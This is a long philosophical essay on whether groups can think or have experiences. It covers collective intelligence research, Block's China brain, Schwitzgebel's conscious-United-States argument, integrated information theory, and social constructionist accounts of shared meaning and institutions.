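The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the general factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variance, almost the same share as in 2010. How the members worked together was the best predictor of a group's score, followed by their individual skills and then by who was in the group. This makes it much less likely that the original result was a fluke. But Woolley was a co-author, and all 22 studies came from the same research programme and used its test battery. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024)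 point out in *High-performing teams* that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, had already pooled eight independent samples totalling 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on more complex tasks. This is half the correlation originally reported for checkers, and about the same as the 0.28 correlation between members' average IQ and group performance in earlier pooled analyses. Rowe and colleagues advised companies, hospitals and schools not to adopt the factor without more evidence.

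Much of the recent disagreement is about how many factors there are. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the data better than one. The two factors resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) in individuals. Twenty-nine groups is a very small sample for this purpose, but *Collective Fluid and Crystallised Intelligence* found the same two factors in 190 groups. The number of factors may also depend on the type of task. Rowe and his colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and others that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but several for less structured ones, such as planning and resolving conflicts.

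In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (November 2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley analysed data from the same number of studies, people and groups as in 2021. They now favoured a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Such models usually place a general ability above the specific ones, so they have refined the original claim rather than withdrawn it. The model fitted best in groups whose members had had time to get used to one another. In their review *Collective Intelligence* (late 2025), Chu, Wang and colleagues say that researchers still define the idea inconsistently and have trouble measuring it.

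The role of the members' own abilities is also unresolved. *A Recipe for Dyadic Collective Intelligence for Well-Structured Tasks* tested 105 pairs of undergraduates and found that the members' individual intelligence and confidence best predicted how well each pair did. Social sensitivity helped, as Woolley and her colleagues had found, but equal turn-taking and the proportion of women didn't.

Groups that do well on one task seem somewhat more likely to do well on others, and how their members interact seems to contribute. Neither side's results settle whether groups think. A group of three conscientious people might do consistently well just because each person pays attention. And a group with no general intelligence might still be a cognitive system with one speciality, like a navigation team that does badly at other tasks.

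### Whose thinking is it?

The philosophers Bryce Huebner and Georg Theiner think the right kind of integration is enough for a group to have cognitive states. As a test, Theiner and his colleagues Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone ask whether a group's capacity depends on how its members are organised. A ship's crew would weigh the same if the navigation team's plotter and a cook swapped jobs, but its ability to fix a position would probably change. The radio groups also seem to pass this test, since it mattered who had trained with whom.

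This can't be the whole test, because a relay team's speed also depends on who runs when, and running a relay isn't thinking. The group must also be organised to handle information. Huebner regards an individual mind as a collection of specialised systems that pass information to one another, none of which understands the whole, and he thinks a group can be organised in the same way. He doesn't credit a group with a mind if it merely carries out a plan made by a few powerful people. The navy's standard drill may not meet this condition, while the arrangement the sailors stumbled on after the compass failed fits his account better.

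Some defenders of group cognition also rely on a principle of social parity. They hold that if a process would count as thinking inside one head, it should count as thinking when it takes place across a group. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig replies that arguments from this principle are either invalid or assume what they need to prove. He extends his analysis of "we walked" to problem solving. For "The team fixed the ship's position" to be true, several people must have contributed to the result, but there need not be a further thinker, even if none of them could have done it alone.

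Robert Rupert makes a more general objection. *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012) summarises his main argument, which is that any intelligent behaviour that can be explained by a group mind can also be explained by individual minds alone. The second explanation is simpler because it posits fewer minds.

Rupert can explain the better radios with two facts about individuals, that Ann remembers the wiring and that Tom knows she does. A defender of group cognition might answer that Tom's knowledge is useless in a group without Ann, so the memory belongs to the pair. But a key is also useless without its lock, and we don't need to say that the two together remember anything. For the ship, Rupert can list what each sailor saw, heard, wrote and drew. The list is longer than "the team worked out its position", but his kind of simplicity is about how many minds there are, not how long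 the explanation is.

The bees are a harder case for Rupert. Seeley et al. derived their equations from rules that single bees follow, so an individual-level explanation exists. But individual minds contribute very little of the intelligence in that explanation. Each scout responds to a site and to the bees around her, while only the swarm compares sites. Rupert could accept this and still deny that the comparison is cognitive.

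Rupert's own proposal for settling such questions, in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, is to take a successful scientific model of some individual mental state and see whether researchers can adapt and extend it to groups. If they can do so with small changes, that is evidence that the individual and group states are of the same kind. The swarm seems to do well on this test for choosing between alternatives, but human groups have done less well so far. Crystallised and fluid intelligence appear in both individuals and groups, but the group version may come directly from the members. Among the 190 pooled groups, for instance, those with more native English speakers did better on language-dependent tasks.

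Future experiments could help decide the matter by measuring what each member of a team knows, how able and careful each is, and what each believes about the others. If these measurements predicted the team's successes and mistakes as well as anything else did, that would favour Rupert. If they predicted these poorly, and a model that treated the team as a single memory correctly predicted what the team would forget and how it would recover after losing a member, Huebner and Theiner would have a strong case. Woolley and her colleagues showed that a group's score predicted its later performance better than its members' intelligence did, but this comparison doesn't go far enough, because intelligence is only one of the individual facts that Rupert could use.

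In *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), Rupert allowed that group minds might prove indispensable to the social or cognitive sciences, though he doubted it. In *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011), he concludes that much depends on what marks a process as cognitive, and that none of the proposed marks has clearly won. On a functionalist view, the navigation team has a good claim to be cognitive, since it gathers evidence, stores it, notices errors and corrects them. Those who hold that a thought must be about something without needing anyone to interpret it can object that the numbers in the ship's log are about lighthouses only because sailors read them that way. This objection has less force against the swarm, which keeps no log for anyone to interpret.

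## Whether a group could have experiences

When fog hides the landmarks, the sailors on a ship's bridge may feel afraid. Even if the navigation team as a whole can think, that does not settle whether the team also feels afraid.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) distinguishes awareness from experience, both of which people call consciousness. Someone is aware of a fact if she knows it, can bring it to mind and can act on it. List thinks groups are literally aware in this sense. A police agency is aware of some clues and misses others. A university even has something like sleep, since its offices close for the vacation and reopen early only in an emergency, such as a scandal. Awareness is a matter of what a system does, so any organisation that does the right things has it. Experience, such as the smell of mothballs, seems to be something more, because one can describe,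 without contradiction, a being that does everything a person does but feels nothing.

The conditions that make a group an agent or a cognitive system don't settle whether it has experiences. Some philosophers, including Dennett on List's reading, hold that explaining how a system functions leaves nothing more to explain. Everyone else needs what List calls a bridge principle, an account of what a system must be like to have experiences.

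Simple bridge principles give strange results. If every agent has experiences, then a thermostat may have them too, because it registers one temperature and works to bring about another. If experience requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, a well-organised committee might qualify while a dog might not. Requiring a living brain like a mammal's excludes groups, but it also excludes intelligent aliens, and a person in a coma would meet the requirement as well as a waking one. Intuition isn't much help either. In one study that List cites, people were much less willing to say that groups have feelings than that they have intentions, but a later study suggested that this reluctance is partly cultural.

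### A nation in place of a brain

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show what the senses detect, buttons move the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple job. For example, when the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together they carry out a complete table of instructions that describes how a particular person's mind works.

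Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the card, and the artificial body receives its orders by radio. For an hour, the system responds to the world exactly as that person would. If someone pricks the body's finger, it cries out, and the state that causes the cry plays the role that pain plays in the person. A functionalist of the kind Block has in mind must say that the system is in pain, but Block thinks there is at least serious doubt about whether it feels anything.

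Block is arguing against functionalism, not against the idea of group minds. Functionalists had complained that identifying pain with a brain state is chauvinistic, because it implies that creatures without brains can't feel pain. Block replies that functionalism has the opposite fault, which he calls liberalism, because it attributes minds to systems that don't have them.

Functionalists might reply that a billion people with radios would be too slow, but Block sees no reason why speed should matter. People could meet intelligent creatures who seemed motionless until someone played back a time-lapse film of them talking. A better reply is that a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to feel pain either. Block answers that people can ignore this doubt about brains because they know they have both brains and pains. They don't know that the nation has pains, and pain isn't needed to explain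 its cries, because its designers built it to imitate someone who cries.

This last point removes one reason for believing that the nation feels pain, but it doesn't show that the nation feels nothing. Block also allows that an absurd-looking conclusion may be acceptable if there is good independent reason to accept the theory that implies it. A functionalist who thinks functionalism has such support can therefore accept that the nation feels pain.

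Paul and Patricia Churchland question how far we can trust intuitions about the Chinese Nation case. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports their claim that a billion people are far too few. Each person handles one combination of state and input, and a table of combinations complex enough for a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so it is hard to know what to think about it. In a common retelling, each citizen plays a neuron, which would take only about a hundred billion people.

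The philosopher Hilary Putnam avoided the problem another way, by stipulating that nothing capable of pain has parts that are separately capable of pain. Block objected that if tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and took over the work of your neurons, this rule would imply that you were no longer conscious, even though you would still talk about your feelings as before.

Even if Block's nation would feel pain, we could conclude little about real nations, because none copies the organisation of a human mind. An argument that real groups have experiences has to start from what those groups already do.

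### Aliens made of insects

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, makes such a case. He takes materialism to be the view that people have experiences because their matter is organised in the right way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits have experiences, because rabbits have brains much like ours.
2. They should also accept that aliens who behave much as we do have experiences, even if their bodies are very different.
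3. Some possible aliens of this kind consist of scattered parts, or of parts that are themselves animals. So neither feature rules out experience.
4. The United States processes information and responds to its surroundings at least as well as a rabbit does.
5. So if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences of its own.

The third step relies on two invented species. The "supersquids" have brains spread over a thousand tentacles, which signal to one another with light. They can detach their tentacles and send them across the sea while continuing to think. The "antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. They think ten times more slowly than people, make friends, hold political office and love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows who Shakespeare was. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be mere prejudice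 to use the gaps between the insects as a reason to deny that the antheads have experiences.

For the fourth step, he compares the connections in a brain with those among people in the United States. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in each eye. If only one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, that also comes to about 10¹⁴ connections. He adds that the country uses its information intelligently. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its own people, and its diplomats report some of its internal states to other countries.

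The calculation generously counts the sight of almost anything people have made, so a brick wall "connects" a passer-by to a bricklayer who may have died long ago. But Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't depend much on the quantity. He agrees that a huge download wouldn't be conscious, and he points out that a mouse is conscious with fewer than 10⁸ neurons.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how they interact. An anthead steered by two intelligent creatures talking in its hump would be a poor candidate for experiences of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may come mostly from one part of its visual system, which then alerts the rest. A conscious animal can therefore have clever parts, but no part of the rabbit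 understands snakes as well as an official in Washington understands the country's policy on Iran. The anthead example is so persuasive partly because no insect in it understands Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel says that filling the antheads with creatures as intelligent as people would make no difference to his argument, but many readers will be less confident of this than he is.

A materialist who rejects the conclusion must also reject an earlier step in the argument. She can say that nobody is conscious, which few people can believe. She can restrict consciousness to creatures with language, but that excludes rabbits and babies, and the United States arguably speaks. She can require neurons, but then she has to explain what they have that the antheads lack. She can also adopt a rule that conscious things cannot be made of other conscious things. The philosopher François Kammerer proposed a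 refined version of this rule. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that Kammerer's version seems ad hoc, may not exclude every existing group, and makes a group's experience depend on odd details inside its members.

Schwitzgebel doesn't insist on the conclusion. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), where he announced the paper, he left readers four options: accept the conclusion, give up materialism, find a principled way to keep materialism without it, or become more sceptical about this style of metaphysics. List takes up the third option.

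### Measuring how far a group hangs together

List relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to this theory, a physical system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information. In a highly integrated system, the parts affect one another so much that the system can't be divided without losing much of that information. Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of integration.

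List uses a simplified version of the measure, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To calculate it, we divide the system in two, set one half at random, and work out how uncertain this makes the next state of the other half. We then do the same in the other direction and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division across which the halves affect each other least, allowing for their size.

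Suppose Ann's brain consists of two lamps, and at every tick of a clock each lamp takes the state the other just had. Setting one lamp at random makes the other's next state as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. The same is true in the other direction, so Ann's Φ is 2 bits. Bob's brain works the same way. If Ann and Bob never interact, the four lamps together have a Φ of zero, because neither brain affects the other.

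Now suppose Ann and Bob talk, so that one of Ann's lamps also flips whenever both of Bob's were on, and one of Bob's flips whenever both of Ann's were on. When the lamps are set at random, each of these flips happens a quarter of the time, which produces about 0.81 bits of uncertainty in each direction. The four lamps together now have a Φ of about 1.6 bits, which is more than zero but less than the 2 bits that Ann and Bob each have.

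List gives three reasons for thinking that Φ is low in real organisations:

- Companies and states consist of departments that do most of their work internally.
- A board of directors would still function fairly well if a random process replaced some of its members.
- Most of a group's information processing takes place inside people's heads.

He concludes that a company's Φ is far lower than a mouse's, and that a company therefore has almost no conscious experience.

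Kramer replies in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that this depends on the group. Footballers can't complete a pass without one another. If one player in a tennis doubles pair started moving at random, the other would have to cover the whole court. Couples who share the work of remembering do some of their thinking between them as well as individually.

The tennis example shows a weakness in List's second reason. Φ measures how much one half's behaviour depends on the other half, not how well the group copes. Directors who kept the company going despite a colleague's random votes might do so by constantly adjusting to those votes, which would raise Φ. Kramer has more trouble with the third reason, because he counts only information relevant to the group's task, whereas Φ takes in every physical state of the system. Even close doubles partners exchange very little information compared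 with what is exchanged within each player's brain. His examples suggest that some groups are better integrated than a company, but not that any group is nearly as integrated as a mouse.

### Only the maximum counts

The theory's exclusion postulate is a second way of ruling out group experience. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), when overlapping sets of units each integrate some information, only the set that integrates the most is conscious. When Ann and Bob talk, the set of four lamps overlaps with Ann's two and with Bob's two. Ann and Bob each score higher than the pair, so they are conscious and the pair isn't.

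In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply this to two people having a conversation. They also describe five small systems that interact as parts of a larger one. Each small system has a Φ of 0.19 and the whole has only 0.03, so each small system has an experience and the whole has none. A group of people always overlaps with each of its members, so it can't be conscious at the same time as they are, however well organised it is. If it integrated more information than its members did, it would become conscious and they would stop being conscious.

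That makes a person's consciousness depend on connections outside her head. Suppose Ann and Bob find a closer way to communicate. Each of Ann's lamps now flips whenever its counterpart in Bob was on, and one of Bob's flips whenever its counterpart in Ann was on. The Φ of the four lamps rises to 3 bits. The wiring inside Ann and Bob hasn't changed, and each alone would still have a Φ of 2 bits, but according to the exclusion postulate neither is conscious any more.

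Schwitzgebel makes the same objection with an election. If a country held a large enough vote on enough questions, the arrival of one more postal ballot might make it integrate more information than any voter's brain. Every voter would then lose consciousness but behave as before. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017), which applies the measure to groups of people and computers, raises a similar worry about a highly integrated democracy. The paper suggests that a version of the theory with a weaker exclusion postulate, or none, might be worth developing.

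Defenders of the theory could accept these results, since they don't define consciousness by behaviour, but doing so would weaken their own evidence. A magnetic pulse produces a complex, widespread response in the brain of a waking person, but a simpler or local one in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers know that this difference tracks consciousness largely because of what people say and do. If a whole electorate could talk normally while feeling nothing, as the theory allows, there is less reason to trust such reports.

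Aaronson also objects to the theory as a whole. He described a possible machine that does nothing but a tedious calculation yet has an enormous Φ, so the theory seems to imply that it is more conscious than a person. List answers that his argument only needs a high Φ to be necessary for a high degree of consciousness, so it doesn't matter if some unconscious machines have one too. This is a fair reply, but almost all the evidence that a high Φ is necessary comes from one kind of organ, the brain, and nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain or a company. List's conclusion is probably right about most organisations, but the theory supports it less than one might expect from such a precise formula.

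### Whether subjects can overlap

The exclusion postulate implies that two conscious subjects never share a part. Two kinds of medical case give reason to doubt the usual assumption that each head contains one subject.

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In an experiment in the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a picture of a snowy scene. When asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The speaking half of his brain seemed to have no information about the snow, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

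Some philosophers conclude that a split-brain patient contains two subjects, and others that he is one subject who can't combine all his information. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say where something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, and respond with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on the left with objects on the right. They took this to mean that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness wasn't. Their interpretation is disputed, partly because some nerve pathways remain intact after the operation. If there are two subjects, someone who cooks, drives and keeps appointments as one agent can contain two fields of experience. That would be further evidence that being one agent doesn't make a system one subject of experience.

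Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. In a 2011 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus reported that their family believed each girl could sense some of what the other sensed. Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana didn't, and Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

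If there was just one taste and both girls had it, then two subjects overlapped, which would count against the exclusion postulate. But the bridge may instead have carried a signal that produced a separate taste in each girl, much as one broadcast produces a picture on two televisions. Tatiana would have reached for her tongue in either case. Most of what is publicly known comes from the family and visiting journalists, and an experiment that could distinguish one shared experience from two similar ones would be hard to design. Even if the twins do overlap, neither contains the other, so their case differs from that of a conscious group, which would contain all its members.

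The philosopher Sam Coleman argues that points of view can't combine into a larger one. If one subject sees only red and another sees only blue, part of what it is like for the first is that there is red and nothing else. A combined subject who saw both colours would have neither that experience nor the second subject's, so it wouldn't contain the two original points of view.

Luke Roelofs, who has written a book about combining minds, rejects the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. In Kramer's account of the reply, each experience may exclude everything else only while it is isolated. Once the two subjects are properly connected, they affect each other, and the red no longer feels like all there is, even to the subject who sees only red.

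This answer removes an argument that combination is impossible, but it is harder to apply to groups, because joining a company doesn't change how red looks. Kramer suggests that a member's experience may change only in the version that contributes to the group's experience, and stay the same for the member. But then there seem to be two experiences, one in the member and one in the group, and it isn't clear that they share anything. Kramer also speculates that a platoon might see and hear through its soldiers in a single stream of experience, without a sense of touch, and that a company would be unconscious outside working hours. But soldiers mostly tell one another what they have seen in words and gestures, which connect them much less closely than a bridge between their brains would.

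### Interests without experience

If the United States has experiences, reorganising its government might hurt the country itself, apart from any effect on its citizens. Schwitzgebel asks whether a conscious Exxon-Mobil would have rights, and says he doesn't know. A group with a rabbit's level of feeling might deserve about as much consideration as a rabbit does, though it would be hard to know what the group enjoyed.

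List thinks the absence of experience explains why groups should have weaker rights than people. He holds that only beings capable of experience matter in their own right. A company may still have a right to make contracts, but only because this serves people's interests. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that corporations have a right to free speech, so the government could not restrict their political spending. On List's view, the Court should have asked whether giving corporations this right is good for people.

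List still thinks that groups can be responsible for what they do. Kramer reports that the philosopher Matthew Baddorf disagrees, because he thinks groups can't have minds without consciousness and can't be held accountable without minds. List would reject the first claim, since he thinks attitudes are defined by their function. If he is right, a company could owe its customers an apology even if it couldn't suffer when they refused it.

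In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) argues that a group can be better or worse off even if it has no experiences. Most philosophers of well-being hold that only conscious beings can be better or worse off. But many of them also accept theories on which a life goes well if the subject's desires are satisfied, or if it contains goods such as achievement. Organised groups seem to have aims, which they sometimes achieve. If a company raises wages and dividends for no good reason, its staff and shareholders benefit, but the company may be worse off because it is losing assets.

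Takahashi also offers a counterexample to the usual requirement. Ian lives for 75 years but spends 60 of them in a vegetative state, without the capacity for experience. People can still say that his life as a whole went badly for him. But Ian did have experiences for the other 15 years, so a rule requiring a subject to be capable of experience at some time in its life would include him and still exclude the washing-machine company.

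Takahashi's own proposal is that something can have well-being only if it can have experiences itself or has a part that has well-being. This would exclude chairs but allow companies, because people belong to them. It fits awkwardly with Berrutti's view that members aren't parts of their group, though Takahashi could replace "has a part" with "consists at least partly of people". Takahashi also compares a group to an apple, which is red because its skin is red. But wholes don't always share the features of their parts, and a choir isn't tall just because its members are.

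Suppose the washing-machine company still aims to expand, but everyone who works for it, owns it or buys from it would be better off if it closed. Takahashi's argument gives some reason to count the closure as a loss to the company. List can agree that the company would fail to achieve its aim, but he would count that failure as a reason to keep it open only if closing it made some person worse off.

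## Social constructionism and shared meaning

When shareholders meet at a company's annual meeting, a raised arm counts as a vote. None of them invented that meaning or can change it alone, so it may seem to belong to a mind larger than theirs.

Most social constructionists see no need for a group mind. They think people create and maintain shared meanings through their interactions. Some of their claims are modest, such as that nobody could vote without a practice of voting. Others are startling, such as that no description is true beyond the community that accepts it.

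### How a notebook becomes an institution

The sociologists Berger and Luckmann (1966) described in *The Social Construction of Reality* how a habit can become an institution. The company's fault register can illustrate this. Suppose the company began as a repair shop with two founders, Ruth and Karl. Karl mended the machines and wrote each fault in a notebook because he had a poor memory. After a few weeks this was a habit, so he no longer had to decide how to track faults and could save his attention for harder problems. Someone alone on a desert island could form a habit in the same way.

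Ruth, who ordered the parts, got into the habit of checking the notebook on Fridays. She and Karl came to expect these habits of each other, and then to see them as what any repairer and any buyer would do. Berger and Luckmann call a practice an institution once people share such expectations about which types of people perform which types of action. But this one was still easy to change. Ruth and Karl remembered why they had started it and could have switched to a blackboard the next day.

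The practice became more fixed when the founders hired new people. To a new repairer, the notebook was simply how the company recorded faults. He hadn't chosen it and perhaps didn't see the point of it, but if he didn't write a fault down, his parts didn't arrive. After telling enough recruits "this is how it's done", the founders began to believe it themselves. Berger and Luckmann describe this step with parents and children. A young child can't yet tell conventions from facts of nature, and thinks a thing couldn't have any other name.

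Berger and Luckmann describe a three-part cycle. People produce a practice (externalization), they come to experience it as a fact (objectivation), and newcomers absorb it (internalization). The newcomers then keep the practice going, which starts the cycle again. Durkheim had stressed that social facts come to individuals from outside, and Berger and Luckmann add that individuals make them.

On Berger and Luckmann's account, the register guides what repairers do even if nobody enforces it. The company needs a penalty for skipping entries only if the practice has partly failed. Yet the register is an institution only as long as people write in it and read it. Berger and Luckmann use "reification" for treating a human product as if it were something else, such as a fact of nature. Allport accused believers in group minds of reifying groups, and they could agree with him about that while still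 insisting that institutions are real and hard to evade.

The cycle is a model, not an experimental finding, and they admit that few parents really start from nothing. It explains why an institution can feel solid to people who could abolish it together, but not why people ended up using the notebook rather than a blackboard. They say one has to know the institution's history to explain that.

### Minds that begin in conversation

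The cycle produces people as well as practices. Berger, in *Religion and World Construction*, says that it is within society that an individual becomes a person at all. The American psychologist Kenneth Gergen took this idea into psychology, and called his approach "constructionism" partly to keep the link with Berger and Luckmann's book. In *The Social Constructionist Movement in Modern Psychology*, Gergen (1985) set out four premises:

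1. What people experience doesn't by itself determine the terms in which they understand it.
2. Those terms are products of exchanges between people at a particular time and place.
3. Whether an understanding survives depends mainly on social processes, such as negotiation and rhetoric, and not on how well it fits the evidence.
4. To describe something is itself a social act, which supports some ways of behaving and discourages others.

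Gergen supports the second premise by citing historians who found that people in some periods didn't regard childhood as a special stage of development. He supports the fourth by pointing out that treating depression as something people suffer has different consequences from treating it as something they choose or perform.

The third premise is the hardest to accept. It is somewhat plausible for descriptions of people, since whether a shove was an attack or a joke may depend partly on what the people present agree to call it. But a repairer who believes that a pump is sound will probably change his mind when he sees it leak, however persuasive his colleagues are.

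Gergen wanted psychologists to explain conduct by how people interact rather than by processes inside the mind. He regards knowledge as something people do together, not something they have in their heads. *The Place of the Psyche in a Constructed World* (1997) applies this to anger. An outburst normally follows an affront, and the other person is then expected to apologise or defend himself. If he apologises, the usual reply is forgiveness. Each step makes sense only because of the others. If a customer went red and shouted at a clerk who had just wished him good morning, nobody would understand it.

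This explains why an outburst is intelligible, but not why one customer with a broken machine shouts while another only sighs. Ron Mallon and Stephen Stich, in *The Odd Couple* (2000), argued that constructionists and evolutionary psychologists often disagree about emotions less than they think. The people of Ifaluk, an atoll in the Pacific, have a word, *song*, for a kind of justified anger. If an emotion includes the local rules about when to feel it and what to do next, *song* is a different emotion from American anger. If an emotion is only the underlying response that those rules shape, the two may be the same. Both sides could accept most of the same facts while defining emotion differently.

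The philosopher Rom Harré also treated conversation as primary, but he gave the individual mind a larger role. In *Mind as a social formation* (1986), he offered an alternative to the view, usually traced to Descartes, that the mind is a private inner realm. In *Persons as the products and the producers of social acts* (2016), he wrote that people come into being through conversational processes of the kind the psychologist Lev Vygotsky studied, and that they also start conversations of their own.

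Vygotsky's account of pointing shows how a gesture might get its meaning from other people. A baby stretches his hand towards a toy that he can't reach, and his mother takes this as a request and passes it to him. In time he stretches out his hand for her to see, and the failed grasp has become a gesture. Vygotsky believed that thinking in words develops in a similar way, as children talk first with other people, then aloud to themselves, and finally in silence.

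Gergen objects that accounts like Harré's still treat mental processes as real things that culture puts into people. He argues that culture can't supply these processes, because a child would already need them to take in the culture. But a child could be born with some abilities, such as seeing a toy and reaching for it, and acquire others, such as making promises, from other people. Harré needs to claim only that the acquired abilities come from conversation.

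In *Persons and their Minds* (2018), the psychologist Svend Brinkmann builds on Harré's work. He describes the mind as a range of skills and dispositions, which people identify by the standards of their shared practices. For example, someone can calculate or remember well or badly, and a brain scan alone doesn't show what counts as doing it well. But Brinkmann rejects the idea that the mind can be reduced to social relations, and he holds that the brain, the body and tools help make the mind possible.

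### One mind or many?

In the interview *Social Constructionist Psychology* (Demuth and Gergen, 2025), Gergen says that social process comes before the person, and that "the dance creates the dancers". For example, he becomes a partner by taking part in a tango and an assailant by taking part in a debate. He rejects the usual starting point for arguments about group minds, which is to take individual minds for granted and ask whether groups have minds as well.

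The tango comparison works better for roles than for people. Dancing the tango makes someone a partner, but she already had a body before the dance, and she feels the pain if her partner steps on her foot. Gergen could answer that earlier social processes made her the person she was before the dance. That may be true of much of what she thinks and wants, but it is less plausible about her pain.

If Harré is right about where minds come from, the shareholder couldn't have intended to vote unless other people had taught her what a vote is. But it doesn't follow that the intention also belongs to those people or to a larger mind that includes them, since someone can learn French from her neighbours and still do her own talking.

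Methodological individualists face a difficulty if they want to describe individuals first and then explain society. They can't begin with a woman who wants to vote against a company's spare-parts scheme, because votes and companies are already social institutions. They would have to begin with wants that involve no institutions, such as hunger, but these rarely explain why people attend a shareholders' meeting. Individualists can instead explain current institutions by the attitudes of people who grew up with earlier ones, but then they never reach a stage at which individuals came before institutions.

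Gergen's own view does not support the idea of group minds either. He complains that researchers nearly always study bounded units, whether single minds or whole cultures, and neglect the relations that produce them. The same complaint would apply to the study of group minds, since a group mind would also be a bounded unit.

### Winks, votes and bargains

In his essay *Thick Description* (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys briefly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend, but a photograph would show no difference. A third boy mimics the wink to make fun of it, and he may have practised first in front of a mirror. A thin description includes only the closing of the eyelid, while a thick description includes whether the boy was twitching, winking, mocking or rehearsing.

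An interpretive explanation is a description of the second kind. It makes a movement intelligible by relating it to a code that other people in the room can read. An interpreter who mistakes the mockery for a real wink will look for a plot that doesn't exist and won't understand why everybody is laughing. So an interpretation can be tested against evidence, even though it isn't a general law about how eyelids move.

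Geertz insisted that such meanings are public. He compared culture to a Beethoven quartet. Musicians need skill and knowledge to play the piece, but nobody thinks the piece is the same as a violinist's skill.

The philosopher Peter Winch, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, gave a reason for this in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). To follow a rule, a person must be able to make a mistake. If the shareholder alone decided each time what counted as voting correctly, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and she would have no rule to follow. She needs a standard that other people could in principle check her against.

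Winch imagined foreign officials who introduce elections to a country that has never had them and persuade people to mark slips of paper and drop them into boxes. He held that these people are voting only if they have some idea of how the slips relate to who governs. A social scientist therefore can't count the votes until she understands what the participants think they are doing. A physicist can decide whether two collisions are of the same kind without this step, because particles have no understanding of their collisions for her to take into account.

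Participants are not the final authority on their own society. Managers, for example, may reject older applicants year after year and sincerely deny having any such policy. Winch left room for this by allowing social scientists to use concepts that participants lack, as long as these are logically tied to concepts that participants have. Economists can talk of a firm's "liquidity preference" because the idea rests on things that business people understand, such as cash and debt. An investigator could similarly describe the managers' bias by starting from what they understand by an applicant and a job.

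In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some meanings belong to a practice and not to any one person. When a trade union bargains with a company, for example, both sides understand what it is to make an offer, to accept one and to break off talks. Taylor contrasted this with a traditional Japanese village that made decisions unanimously. The villagers might discuss a matter for days, but they weren't separate parties making deals, and their practice had no distinction between entering and leaving negotiations.

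People can share meaning in this sense without agreeing. The union and the company may disagree about everything under negotiation, and each may think the other is lying, but they can do this only because they both know what an offer is. A researcher who surveyed everyone's opinions about the talks and added them up would miss this shared understanding, because her questions would already assume it.

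Taylor concluded that such meanings are not just in the participants' minds. An individualist can reply that bargaining consists in how people are disposed to act and what they expect of one another. If all those dispositions changed, bargaining would disappear. Taylor's example supports the claim that shared meanings aren't opinions more strongly than the claim that they are something beyond people's conduct.

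### How paper becomes money

Searle gave a more exact account of institutions in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), where he distinguished two kinds of rule. Some, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, regulate an activity that could exist without them. Others, which he called constitutive rules, make the activity possible. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces around a board, but they couldn't play chess. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C".

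A piece of paper issued by the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing under the proper authority (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Its physical properties are enough for it to mark a page in a book, but it can settle a debt only while people continue to accept such notes as money. Searle explains this acceptance by the we-intentions in their individual minds.

The rule applies to a type of thing, so nobody has to think about each note. A new note that slips through a crack in the floor of the printing works is still money, even if no one ever sees it. A perfect forgery is not money, even if every shopkeeper accepts it, because the Bureau didn't issue it. Everybody can therefore be wrong about a particular note. But Searle held that people couldn't all be wrong about whether dollar notes in general are money, because that depends on people treating them as money.

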